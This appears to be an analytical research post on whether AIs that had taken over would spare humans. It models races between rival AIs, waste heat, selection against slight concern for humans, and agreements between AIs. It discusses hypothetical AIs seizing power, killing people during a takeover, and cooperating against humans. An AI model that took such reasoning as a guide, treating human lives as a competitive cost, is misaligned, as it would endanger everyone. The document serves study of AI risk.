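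Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does, he expects about 89% of people to die. We get the same number by assuming that all the takeovers fall into the first two groups and that the middle group loses half its people on average:

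(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If Levin reasoned this way, he thinks there is almost no chance of a takeover that nearly everyone survives. The split he describes would then be mostly between worlds where AI takes over and worlds where it doesn't, and slight concern would hardly matter.

Levin's argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that has only just won, or that lets people see their world being destroyed while they can still resist. It is weaker for a dominant AI that could disarm everyone first. Levin thinks this would take almost instant control, and enough concern for humans to make the AI choose a harder, bloodless takeover but not enough to stop it killing billions by accident. But an AI that could easily disarm everyone wouldn't need such a precise level of concern, because even slight concern could be enough to make it get people into shelters once they were no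 longer a threat.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when today's models defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A future AI might run a physics experiment whose results disturbed its picture of the world so much that it decided to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. An AI in that state might not weigh a month's delay against a quarter of a galaxy.

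## How a race raises the price of sparing humans

A dominant AI that waited a month to protect humans would lose about one part in 66 billion of the galaxies it could have reached. An AI that waited as long while facing an equal rival could lose a third of what it would otherwise have had, because the rival would keep growing during that month and could later take resources the first AI would have reached.

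### A month's pause with a rival

Suppose two AIs each run half of all industry, and each doubles in size every month. One stops growing for a month to get people to safety while the other carries on and becomes twice as big. The AI that paused then goes back to doubling every month, so the ratio between them stays the same. If they finally divide the reachable resources in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets a third of the total instead of half, which is a third less than it would have had.

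The two AIs together lose almost nothing from the pause. It leaves their combined industry at three quarters of what it would have been, which is about 13 days behind.

| Who pauses for a month | First AI's share | Second AI's share | Reachable galaxies lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| Only the first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 part in 160 billion |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 part in 66 billion |

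An AI loses a lot by pausing only if the other doesn't pause. If both pause, each keeps its half and loses only the tiny fraction a dominant AI would lose.

A weight of one in a million on human survival is easily enough for a dominant AI to spare humans, because the price is only about a billionth. In this race, the price is a third, so an AI would need a weight of more than a quarter. An AI with a weight of one in a million would pause for less than eight seconds to spare them.

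The price also depends on how much industry the rivals have. If they hold a share *r* of the total, an AI that pauses for one doubling time loses this fraction of what it would have had:

r / (1 + r)

With nine equal rivals, an AI would lose 47%. An AI that ran 99% of all industry would lose about 1%, which is still 10,000 times more than a weight of one in a million would justify. An AI with that weight would pause only if its rivals held less than about a millionth of all industry, or if it could stop them growing while it waited.

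### How fast the AIs grow

Nobody knows how fast AI-run industry could double its output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could do so roughly every year. His estimate assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so he thinks growth would probably be faster. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week.

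| Time each AI takes to double | Its share after a month's pause | Fraction of its resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 91% |
| 1 month | 33% | 33% |
| 1 year | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| 10 years | 49.9% | 0.3% |

Even the smallest loss in the table is nearly 3,000 times what an AI would accept if it gave humans a weight of one in a million. Slow growth also helps less than the table suggests, because an AI with slow industry would probably need more than a month to build what humans needed.

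An AI that kept spending a large part of its output on humans would fall further behind its rivals every year. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. Over ten years it would double six times, while a rival that reinvested everything would double ten times. If the two started at the same size, the slower economy's share of their combined output would fall from a half to one seventeenth. Binder expects the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output for this reason. Over many generations of AIs, the same pressure might also change which values were common.

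### What would lower the price

Protecting humans might not require a complete pause. Suppose one of two equal AIs spends 1% of its output on people at first, and the amount stays the same while its industry grows. It ends up permanently 1% smaller than it would have been, so its final share is 49.7% instead of 50%, a relative loss of about half a percent. In general, the fraction of its final share that such an AI loses is about half the fraction of output it spends on people at the start. An AI that gives humans a weight of one in a million would therefore be willing to spend up to about two millionths of its initial output on them.

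The AI could reach that level by waiting until it was much bigger, but Earth might be unlivable by then. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1% a year, its waste heat makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years, whatever the source of the energy. That is about 14 doublings, which would take about 14 years if AIs doubled their energy use every year, or about 14 months if they doubled it every month.

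After fourteen doublings from humanity's present energy use, industry would have slightly more power than Earth receives from the Sun, and each of the two AIs would be running on about 98,000 trillion watts. If one of them then began running shelters that used as much power as humanity does today, the price would be about one 16,000th, some 60 times too high for an AI with a weight of one in a million. Running eight billion people as uploads on 160 gigawatts would have a price just under a millionth, which that AI would barely accept. The real prices would be higher, because these figures leave out the work of building the shelters or scanning everyone's brain.

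Moving industry off Earth early enough would make it much easier for an AI to spare humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as Earth. The interview's introduction describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around and predicts that it will push economic activity into space. An AI whose industry filled the solar system could leave Earth alone and lose only about half a billionth of its capacity.

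But if an AI still had half its factories on Earth and gave them up while an equal rival kept all of its own, it would be left with a third of their combined factories, the same share as if it had paused for one doubling. AIs in a race would also have no reason to leave Earth merely because space was better, since they could use both for as long as both helped them grow.

### Whether early size decides the final shares

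The example also assumes that an AI that is bigger early on ends up with more. If each AI already owned half the reachable resources and neither could take anything from the other, the AI that paused for a month would lose only as much as a dominant AI would. Partial security wouldn't be enough. If the AIs had settled who owned 90% of the resources and were racing for the other 10%, the one that paused would lose a third of its part of that 10%, or 3.3% of everything it expected. For a weight of one in a million to outweigh the loss, the contested part would have to be smaller than about three millionths of the resources.

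An AI that fell behind might also catch up. A RAND report describes one view that early leads in advanced AI tend to disappear, because rivals can invest and imitate, and an opposing view that a leader could stay ahead permanently. If the AI that paused could catch up by copying its rival's factories and designs, it would lose only the month.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* takes such copying seriously, but explains how a small lead could still become overwhelming. If growth keeps getting faster, the leader always grows at a higher rate than its rivals and could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Suppose two AIs start with equal output, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with a month. In just under two months, an AI that never paused would double its output ten times, while one that paused for the first month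 would double only about once and have 0.2% of the total.

Growth can't speed up forever, but a limit on growth helps the slower AI only if each AI has its own. If each could use a fixed amount of land and energy, the one that paused would reach its limit a month late and then match its rival. If they shared a single limit, such as how much heat Earth can get rid of, the faster AI could use most of that capacity before the slower one had grown enough to claim its share.

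The final shares might depend more on who reaches distant galaxies first than on industry, in which case an AI could lose even more by pausing. If launching all the probes took only six hours, as Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design would allow, an AI that was ready a month before its rival could finish before the rival had sent any. But the rival could overtake those probes if it made slightly faster ones. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so if the probes travelled at close to the speed of light, one that left a month late would catch up by the end of the trip if it were faster by one part in 30 million.

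An AI might not care how much of the universe it gets. If one galaxy were enough for everything it wanted, it would lose nothing by getting a third of the universe instead of half, as long as its larger neighbour left it alone. But if it expected an attack, it would still have to keep up with that neighbour.

### War between AIs

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, and he was thinking mainly of war. In the example with monthly doubling, the two-day lead he mentions would raise an AI's share only from 50% to about 51%. Two days would matter as much as he suggests only if the AIs grew much faster or were in a fight that a small lead could decide.

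War increases what an AI must give up to spare humans, because the AI could lose everything. Suppose two evenly matched AIs fight over all the reachable resources, and protecting humans would lower one AI's chance of winning from 50% to 49%. Its expected share of the resources would fall by a fiftieth, which is 20,000 times the most it would give up if its concern for humans had a weight of one in a million. People's farms, power stations and factories might be worth almost nothing to AIs in the long run, but during a war they could easily change an AI's chance of winning by a percentage point.

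Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill people during a takeover for essentially the same reason. Something that would be a low priority for AI society as a whole becomes crucial to an AI fighting an equal. Greenblatt adds in his notes for Redwood Research that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. The other AIs' slight concern for humans wouldn't stop that AI unless they were willing to fight over humans.

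Greenblatt seems less worried that competition would overcome slight concern, because that would happen only if the racing AIs couldn't coordinate and protecting humans took a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. He gives a 20% chance that slight concern isn't enough, and competition is one of his three reasons, along with impatience and neglect. But he counts killing during a takeover separately, while Christiano's worry about conflict covers fights over power as well as industrial races, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

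The example of the month's pause meets both of Greenblatt's conditions, and it shows that the second depends heavily on the form protection takes. A full pause has a price of a third. Shelters that used 1% of an AI's output at first would have a price of half a percent, which an AI with very slight concern would reject but an AI that put a weight of one in a hundred on human survival would accept. Since Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that the motive is stronger than one in a thousand, a lower-priced form of protection could matter a good deal.

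### If one AI wins quickly

Soares expected a single AI to get far enough ahead to end any conflict quickly. If he is right, sparing humans might not put an AI at a large disadvantage for long enough to decide what happens to them. Even with industry doubling every month, overheating Earth would take more than a year. An AI that beat its rivals within a few weeks could then slow down, and it would lose no more by sparing humans than any other dominant AI would.

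A short war could still kill everyone. The AIs would gain the most from a small advantage while the outcome was undecided, and an AI that expected a decisive result within days would have very little reason to hold back for the sake of humans.

Readers of Soares's essay disagreed about whether one AI could pull so far ahead. One thought AI might take a little over three years to go from doing 20% of AI research and development to doing all of it, then about six months to approach the limits of what existing supercomputers could run. Another replied that this would give several competing groups enough time to develop their own AIs. The first agreed that this was plausible, but no more than 80% likely.

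He expected that several AIs would still work together to take power from humans. He compared them to the colonial powers and to rival groups of conquistadors, who constantly fought one another while conquering other peoples. He imagined that the AIs would eventually negotiate peace with one another, but the humans they had conquered might see little difference between several AIs and one. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that rivalry would protect humans, but it also suggests that AIs able to cooperate against humans might be able to agree to slow their race.

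The AIs might also stop racing once it was clear who would win. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page that collects arguments on both sides, points out that racing makes sense only while the winner is uncertain enough. If AIs could measure one another's strength accurately, the weaker ones might give up early and accept whatever the leader offered. The leader could then spare humans much sooner without risking its lead.

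### Restraint that saves nobody

An AI that pauses to spare humans might lose part of its share without saving anyone. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that could switch to a less dangerous pesticide. If the switch raises the company's expenses, it may lose business to a competitor that still uses the cheaper one, and just as much of the dangerous pesticide ends up in the fields. Binder makes a similar point about governments. If one US state bans robots, the factories move to a neighboring state, and even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, some other country would probably go ahead.

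Waste heat works the same way. Suppose two AIs of equal size double every month, and one stops growing for good because its factories are about to make Earth too hot. A month later, the other gives off about as much heat alone as both did when the first stopped. The first AI has given up nearly all of its future to give people at most about another month. With ten equal AIs, the other nine would make up the difference in less than five days.

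An AI that spared humans only because it valued their survival would have no reason to hold back from heating the planet if humans were going to die anyway. An AI that followed a strict rule against harming people might still hold back, but it would fall behind rivals that went on heating the planet.

The AI would have to protect people from its rivals as well as from itself to save anyone. It could build shelters, move people into space, store them as uploads, or attack the AIs causing the damage. Greenblatt's example is an AI that has to build huge shelters because its competitors are boiling the oceans. He thinks an AI that gives humans a weight of only one in a million or one in a billion might lack the resources to build them in an all-out race, although he is fairly optimistic that AIs would agree to slow down before the race became that intense.

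Keeping the shelters cool would probably be the easier part. If the air outside were at 100°C and the rooms at 25°C, an ideal cooling system would need about 25 watts to remove the 100 watts of heat that each person's body gives off. Real systems would need more, and would also have to remove heat from lights, machinery and leaks through the walls, but the total would still be a tiny part of the AI's power.

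Building the shelters in time would be much harder. To house eight billion people in a year, the AI would have to finish places for about 22 million a day, starting while its industry was still small and each place took a relatively large share of its output. With 14 years, about 1.6 million places a day would be enough. The AI would also have to guard the shelters, because its rivals could use the metal in them and the land under them. If several AIs had slight concern, they could divide the work, but each would do better in the race if it left the building to the others.

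## Whether competition would select slight concern away

An AI in a race might want to spare humans but decide that doing so would put it too far behind its rivals. Over a longer period, AIs that want to spare humans could also die out, because they win fewer resources and leave fewer successors than AIs that don't. The mix of AIs would shift without any AI changing its mind, much as a species changes when some animals have more surviving young than others.

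Eli Tyre, a contributor to LessWrong, made this argument in reply to Christiano's case for slight AI kindness. Tyre expects capable AIs to build more AIs, which will build others in turn. These AIs will differ slightly in how much they care about humans, and some will be more careful than others about what they create. Those that are best at seizing resources, and that build successors who are also good at it, will become a larger share of all AIs. After many generations, AIs will value whatever helped their ancestors spread early on, and those values will shape the rest of the future. Tyre thinks this process is especially likely to erode very small amounts of caring.

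On this view, slight concern saves humans only if the early AIs have some of it and AIs learn to coordinate before many generations have passed. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, since they should be able to avoid mistakes like wasting shared resources in a pointless contest, but they might not learn in time.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a broader version of the argument in 2023. He expected companies and armed forces to keep choosing and copying whichever AIs performed best. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will tend to do better and spread. Hendrycks called the resulting AIs selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

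One of his examples is infanticide among lions. A male that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. But a kind lion loses much of his chance to reproduce, whereas an AI might give up only a billionth of its resources to spare humans. Selection against a trait with so small a disadvantage is extremely slow.

### How long selection would take

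Suppose half of all AIs have slight concern and the other half don't, and the two groups are otherwise identical. In each generation, the concerned AIs gain a fraction *s* less than the others. After *n* generations, the concerned group has shrunk relative to the other by a factor of

(1 − s)ⁿ

This reaches one half after about 0.7/s generations. The time in years depends on how quickly AIs replace one another. Hendrycks imagined AIs modifying their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out that training a new model now commonly takes three to six months.

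| Fraction lost per generation | Generations until concern halves relative to its rivals | Time at 1,000 generations an hour | Time at one generation every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 700 million | 79 years | 170 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | 700,000 | 4 weeks | 170,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 42 minutes | 170 years |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 4 minutes | 17 years |
| 1 in 3 | 1.7 | 6 seconds | 5 months |

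The strength of selection against slight concern depends on what share of its resources an AI must give up to spare humans, and competition can raise that share from a billionth to a third. Christiano said that selection against tiny amounts of kindness is close to trivial. He is right on almost any timetable if the share is a billionth, but Tyre could easily be right instead if it is a hundredth.

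The fastest timetable probably exaggerates the danger, because an AI that rewrites its code every few seconds doesn't gain or lose 1% of its factories with each rewrite. If AIs compete mainly by building more industry, doublings of industry are a better measure of time than code edits. Only about 45 doublings separate humanity's present power use from the Sun's full output. After those doublings, a group of AIs that grew 1% more slowly than a rival of the same initial size would still be 73% as large as the rival. One that grew a billionth more slowly would be smaller by about three parts in 100 million. Selection could go much further if AIs replaced one another on the same computers, because it could then continue without growth.

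The table also assumes that AIs sacrifice resources for humans in every generation. That is true of an AI that always gives humans 1% of its income, or that follows a rule against some profitable kind of behaviour. But an AI with satiable concern, which spends a fixed amount on shelters, falls behind only once, and its successors don't fall further behind each time they double. Mohseni's model, in which AIs that leave resources to humans steadily fall behind, describes a continuing loss better than a single one.

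An AI with slight concern also can't lose much because of it, since it will give up only a little for humans. If it consistently follows a weight of one in a million, it gives up at most about a millionth of its resources, so selection needs at least 700,000 generations to halve the share of such AIs. Competition would make it stop acting on its concern long before the concern disappeared. Selection threatens stronger concern more, because an AI willing to give up a tenth of its resources for humans could lose that much.

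### Other ways to lose a small concern

A trait that carries a competitive disadvantage of a billionth could easily disappear for reasons unrelated to that disadvantage. If one new AI in 10,000 failed to inherit its predecessor's concern and none ever regained it, the share of AIs with the concern would halve in about 7,000 generations. This is 100,000 times faster than selection would remove it. Millidge has warned about a similar drift in culture. AIs would keep learning from one another and revising their opinions, and even random changes would almost always take them away from what humans want.

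Luck also matters more than selection when the differences are this small. In a population of a million AIs, chance would largely decide the fate of a trait that put its owners at a disadvantage of a billionth per generation. The trait could also spread alongside a more useful one. If the AIs that cared about humans happened to be 1% better at designing chips, that advantage would be ten million times larger than the loss from sparing humans, and their concern would spread along with their skill. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it could just as easily spread a lack of concern.

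AIs can change themselves deliberately, which might threaten slight concern for humans more than blind selection does. One participant in the discussion where Tyre made this argument pointed out that it might take a great many mutations to remove a one-in-a-million handicap, but an AI that had decided only winning mattered might need very little thought to remove it.

An AI that cares about humans, however, has a reason not to remove that concern from its successors. It would gain the resources they no longer spent on humans, but lose the human lives it valued. It would accept that only if sparing humans took more resources than it was willing to give up, and then it wouldn't have spared them anyway. The danger is greater when someone else designs the successor. A company choosing between two AI managers might pick the one that never objected on people's behalf, without knowing or caring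 why it was slightly more profitable.

### Competing first and caring later

Greenblatt replied to Tyre that an AI doesn't need to value power for its own sake to compete well. If it cares about the long run, it can see that it will need power later and do whatever a purely power-seeking AI would do. Once it is safe, it can act on its other values. Selection would favour AIs that plan ahead, and such AIs might have almost any values.

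Tyre agreed that this was possible but thought it might come too late. An AI can succeed either because it wants the things that help it spread or because it is patient enough to pursue them for other reasons. Tyre expected the earliest AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent, roughly as people are. Selection would then at first act more on what AIs wanted, and later more on how well they planned. The fewer generations there were before patient planners took over, the more of the slight concern would survive.

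Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) named the idea behind Greenblatt's reply. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains them about as much influence, which they can then use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra mark is never a disadvantage.

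Strategy-stealing applies even more directly to two AIs. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way, and they behave differently only at the end, when one uses the resources for happiness and the other for paperclips. An AI that wanted paperclips and also cared slightly about humans could compete just as well, as long as it could put off acting on that concern.

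Christiano proposed the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he and the researcher Wei Dai discussed in the comments how it might fail. Dai argued that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. People may also care less about the distant future than their AI rivals do, which would let the AIs gain a larger share of it. Christiano thought this might be a one-time loss that left later competition unchanged, but Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be very large. Both problems could also affect a slightly concerned AI, which might be less able or less patient than its rivals.

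Copying a rival's strategy also works only if an AI can trust its successors to keep its values. An AI that doesn't care what its successors want can copy itself freely and try risky designs, while an AI with a purpose has to check each new design first. If the checks took 1% of its effort, it would fall behind by about 1% per generation, however little it spent on humans. But an AI that wanted paperclips would need the same checks, so AIs with no lasting purpose would have an advantage over all AIs that have one. Adding slight concern for humans to the values an AI already protects might add almost nothing to the work of checking.

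### Where copying the winner fails

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive unlimited competition. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off than they could have been and so gives everyone a reason to agree to stop. The second is that some values might do worse in competition even if no one wastes anything. An agreement won't solve this second problem if the winners are already getting what they want.

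His main example is an AI he compares to a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. Suppose it reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. The locust would do so, but an AI that wanted to make paperclips would refuse, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. The paperclip AI can't copy the locust's strategy without destroying what it was competing for, and it can't persuade the locust to slow down, because the locust likes burning galaxies.

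Whether locusts would win depends on how well other AIs could defend what they held. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, because resources there are far apart and attackers have to send their forces a long way. On that view, even unrestrained locusts would destroy only about 20% of the value of the future on average. This is somewhat reassuring about distant galaxies but much less so about Earth, where the AIs would start out close together.

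Moral constraints are another weakness, because an AI that won't lie or steal can't copy a rival that does. The disadvantage could be much larger than the resources the AI devotes to humans, since a single well-timed lie might win a war. An AI whose concern was a strict rule against harming people could therefore lose to one that liked having people around but would sacrifice some of them. Carlsmith accepts that the comparison depends on the opponent. A rival with different scruples might be just as restricted, and failures of strategy-stealing sometimes help the better side.

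He also mentions that AIs with good values may have to protect frail biological humans, a weakness their rivals don't share. This is the most serious problem for slight concern. An AI that wants a happy universe can wait a million years and then create happy beings. But if it wants the people now alive to go on living, it has to act before industry makes Earth unlivable, which in a fast race could be little more than a year away. An AI that waits until it has won to help people can't save those who die during the contest.

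An AI could partly avoid the problem by recording people's brains and reviving them as uploads later. It would still have to scan everyone in time, and any pause to do so would let its rivals gain on it. But storing the records would then take very little material and almost no further resources until the AI was safe from its rivals. Competition would therefore favour AIs that would accept storing people over AIs that insisted on keeping them alive. People who don't believe an upload would be them would consider this death.

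Greenblatt conceded that if AIs wait but the competitive pressure never ends, he expects all the survivors to behave as if they cared only about long-run power, whatever their real motives. An AI that still cared about humans but could never safely act on that concern would treat them exactly as an indifferent AI would. His reply to Tyre therefore works only if the competition ends, and it would have to end soon to help people now alive.

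### Dying out in a fairly kind world

In 2025, the LessWrong writer Raemon argued that most biological humans would probably die out even if the arrival of advanced AI went fairly well. Raemon assumed that AIs improve gradually, that superintelligences have a moderate chance of being somewhat nice, and that people build good defences against runaway AIs. In this scenario, Earth begins as a protected zone, but nobody fully solves the problem of making AIs share human values, and no single authority takes charge.

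Raemon guessed that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. Some might have died, while others might have been uploaded with doubtful consent or changed themselves beyond recognition to keep up. Raemon thought 80 years was very unrealistic and didn't believe the hopeful starting assumptions either, but wanted to answer people who expect the world to muddle through.

According to this argument, digital minds can copy and change themselves so easily that at least one group of them will eventually decide to spread as fast as it can. At first the solar system has plenty of unused material, so the others can be generous. Once the AIs have used or claimed all of it, the groups that took the most have the most descendants. If the others waited even a year to stop this, the AIs might already have gone through what to them would be hundreds or thousands of years of change.

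Raemon borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that people today live in an unusual "dream time". For most of history, populations grew until people had barely enough to eat. In the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so people have had more to spend on things like helping strangers. If AIs multiplied until they had used up their surplus, they might no longer be free to be kind.

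Raemon uses the video game *Factorio*, in which players build factories on an inhabited planet, to show how a well-meaning power could end up taking what it wants. Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures and even gave up an oil field in the middle of one of their colonies, then searched for a long time before finding another. But pollution from an iron mine provoked the creatures into attacking, and destroying their small camp began to look like the merciful choice. Raemon didn't do it, and died in the game soon afterwards. The example shows how a concerned AI might face the same decision repeatedly as its industry grew, though it illustrates temptation rather than selection.

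Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that if a region of space can be defended, whoever holds it can lose the competition for the rest of the universe and still survive. Another thought AIs might turn out to share human values even though nobody had found a way to guarantee it. A third imagined the most powerful humans and their AIs agreeing to limit competition and each contributing a little to keep everyone else alive. Raemon granted that superintelligences that saw the danger could agree to prevent it, but said they would have to act while those that cared about anything besides growth were still strong enough to enforce the agreement.

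Some readers thought Raemon's solution was as dangerous as the competition it was meant to address. Stopping every group of AIs that tries to spread too fast requires an authority with enormous power, and nobody knows how to make such an authority kind or keep it that way. One reader compared the problem to planning for the whole industrial age after seeing a steam engine in 1712. These objections are good reasons to be careful about the solution, but they don't make the competition less dangerous.

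Raemon's timetable looks too short if selection has to remove concern from AIs that already protect Earth. Once their industry fills the solar system, leaving Earth alone reduces their capacity by only about half a billionth. Even at 1,000 generations an hour, selection would take about 160 years at that disadvantage to halve the ratio of protectors to rivals.

Humans could die much sooner if an AI that never cared about them took Earth. AIs that wanted to protect humans would then have to use resources to defend the planet as well as leave it alone. If defence took 1% of their output in every generation, they would give up 20 million times as much as they would by only leaving Earth alone, and selection could work against them quickly. The argument therefore depends less on how fast concern for humans disappears than on whether AIs with that concern can easily defend a planet against AIs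 without it.

### What could stop the selection

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone having to decide that farming was better.

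Assadi thinks at least one of three things would have to happen to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but lead to outcomes people don't want. Several powers could agree to avoid such practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could live as it liked without losing its territory. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farming peoples couldn't reach them across the ocean.

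If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, it must be at least as likely as the failure of all three. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to there being no world government, a 50% chance to coordination also failing in that case, and a 50% chance to defence then being too weak. The chance of an evolutionary future is at least

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%

Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate and uses these numbers only to illustrate how confident people must be about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger. The calculation leaves out futures in which humans go extinct or AIs seize power first.

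Assadi is writing about whether humanity will choose its future, but AIs that had taken over would need the same conditions to keep their own values. A dominant AI would meet the first condition by having no rivals. But if it ran many copies of itself and gave more computing power to whichever got the best results, it would still have to make sure that none of them did better by neglecting humans.

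Saving people now alive would also require a much shorter arrangement. It would only have to last until they got somewhere safe, whereas an arrangement to keep competition from shaping most of the distant future has to last almost forever. Assadi notes that even a million-year world government would cover only a tiny fraction of the time ahead. But one of the defensive advantages Assadi mentions would come far too late to help people now alive, because the expansion of the universe won't put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach for tens of billions of years.

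AIs might also be much better than people at keeping their values the same. They don't have to age or die, they can make exact copies of themselves, and they can use error correction to protect stored information. Assadi suggests that if their goals drifted, they might restore an earlier version. This would reverse most accidental loss of concern, but only if the AIs wanted their old values back. It also wouldn't stop AIs with other values from growing faster than them.

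Recent history may make competition look weaker than it is because, as Assadi points out, technology has been changing so fast that few practices have had time to win before conditions changed again. Selection could become more thorough if technology stopped improving. Slight concern for humans might therefore survive a short, chaotic period of growth better than a long, stable one, but Earth would also be most likely to overheat during the chaotic period.

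### Whether competition could produce concern

Competition doesn't always remove kindness, since it helped to produce kindness in humans. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge argues that human values aren't arbitrary or inexplicable, since they came from the same harsh competition for limited resources that produced the rest of life's complexity. If AIs competed under similar conditions, they might develop some values that humans would recognise.

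People who need one another's help do better if they keep promises, punish cheats and care about their friends, and the same might be true of AIs of similar strength. But humans would no longer have much to offer such AIs, which could hold values that humans would recognise without applying them to humans. In a discussion of Millidge's ideas, one reader agreed that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but found the way humans treat other animals discouraging. Another thought cooperation might be a very common result of competition but still exclude humans.

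Humans are sometimes kind to animals that can't repay them, which is why Christiano thought something similar could happen in AIs. Millidge's argument supports him to the extent that AIs develop broad habits of cooperation and apply them a little too widely. Competition wouldn't quickly remove this kindness if it took only a billionth of the AIs' resources, but it might do so within a few dozen generations if the kindness lost them a few per cent each generation.

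Tyre hoped that coordination would save slight concern by ending the competition, but one reader suggested that coordination could eliminate that concern instead. Without coordination, some AIs would probably keep small values that selection had never removed and nobody had bothered to delete. Coordinated AIs might review their values more carefully and delete any that seemed pointless. If 1,000 AIs each had an independent 1% chance of keeping some concern for humans, at least one would almost certainly keep it, while a single new design used by all of them might have only a 1% chance of doing so.

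But one AI that cared about humans and had a thousandth of the total power might be unable to stop the other 999 from making Earth unlivable. Coordinated AIs would also gain very little by deleting a concern that used a billionth of their resources, and any AI that still had it would have a reason to object. The suggestion is most plausible if the AIs replaced themselves with an entirely new design, because they could then lose their concern for humans by forgetting to include it.

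## Whether AIs could agree to leave humans alone

An AI that pauses alone for a month to protect humans can lose a third of its resources to an equal rival, but if both pause, they lose almost nothing. The main reply to the race argument is therefore that the AIs could agree to slow down together. Slight concern might then be enough to spare humans, as it would be under one dominant AI.

### Why both AIs would race without an agreement

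Suppose two AIs of equal size double every month, and each gives human survival a weight of one in a million. Humans survive only if both AIs pause, because either could overheat Earth by itself. The results below list the first AI's outcome first, on a scale where each AI gets 1 if neither pauses.

| | Second AI pauses | Second AI races |
|---|---|---|
| First AI pauses | 1.000001 and 1.000001 | 0.67 and 1.33 |
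| First AI races | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 |

The first AI does better by racing, whatever the second does. It gets 1.33 instead of 1.000001 if the second pauses, and 1 instead of 0.67 if the second races. The second AI is in the same position, so both race and humans die, although both AIs would have preferred to pause together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Such an agreement would be unusually hard to keep. If both AIs kept an agreement to pause, each would gain the equivalent of a millionth of what it expected to own, but it could gain a third by breaking the agreement. People often keep agreements for fear that the other side will stop cooperating too, but here a cheat would lose only the millionth if that happened. To deter cheating, the AIs would have to be able to take resources from a cheat. If they had a 50% chance of catching it, they would need to threaten to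 take two thirds of what it expected to own.

Quick detection would greatly reduce what an AI could gain by cheating. An AI would gain 33% by racing secretly for a month, but only about 1% if its rival caught and matched it after a day. If the rival reacted within eight seconds, the gain would be about a millionth, no more than the AI would lose by letting humans die.

### Checking and enforcing a deal

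The AIs could keep growing if they agreed to limit the heat that each gives off on Earth and to build everything else in space. Satellites could detect the extra heat from a large breach. A general pause in growth would be harder to check, because an AI could design better factories during the pause and start building them as soon as it ended.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of a world with many AIs, points out that people spend a lot of time and money finding someone to make a deal with, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. It suggests that AI assistants could do all of this with much less time and money. The essay is about AIs that work for people, but AIs that had taken over could use the same methods with one another.

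Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once. Andrew Critch and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, studied such programs. In the simplest version, each program pauses if the other's code is identical to its own, and races otherwise. Neither can gain by cheating, because a program that cheated would have different code, so the other would race too. An AI would still have to prove that the code it showed was the code that ran its factories, and that it had no secret factories.

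AIs might also merge, which Tyre mentions among the tricks that people sometimes expect superintelligences to use. Ten equal AIs might build a successor that gave each one's aims equal weight. If only one of them valued human survival at all, with a weight of one in a million, the successor would give it a weight of one in ten million. The successor would have no rivals, and that weight would still be thousands of times more than it needed to accept a month's delay.

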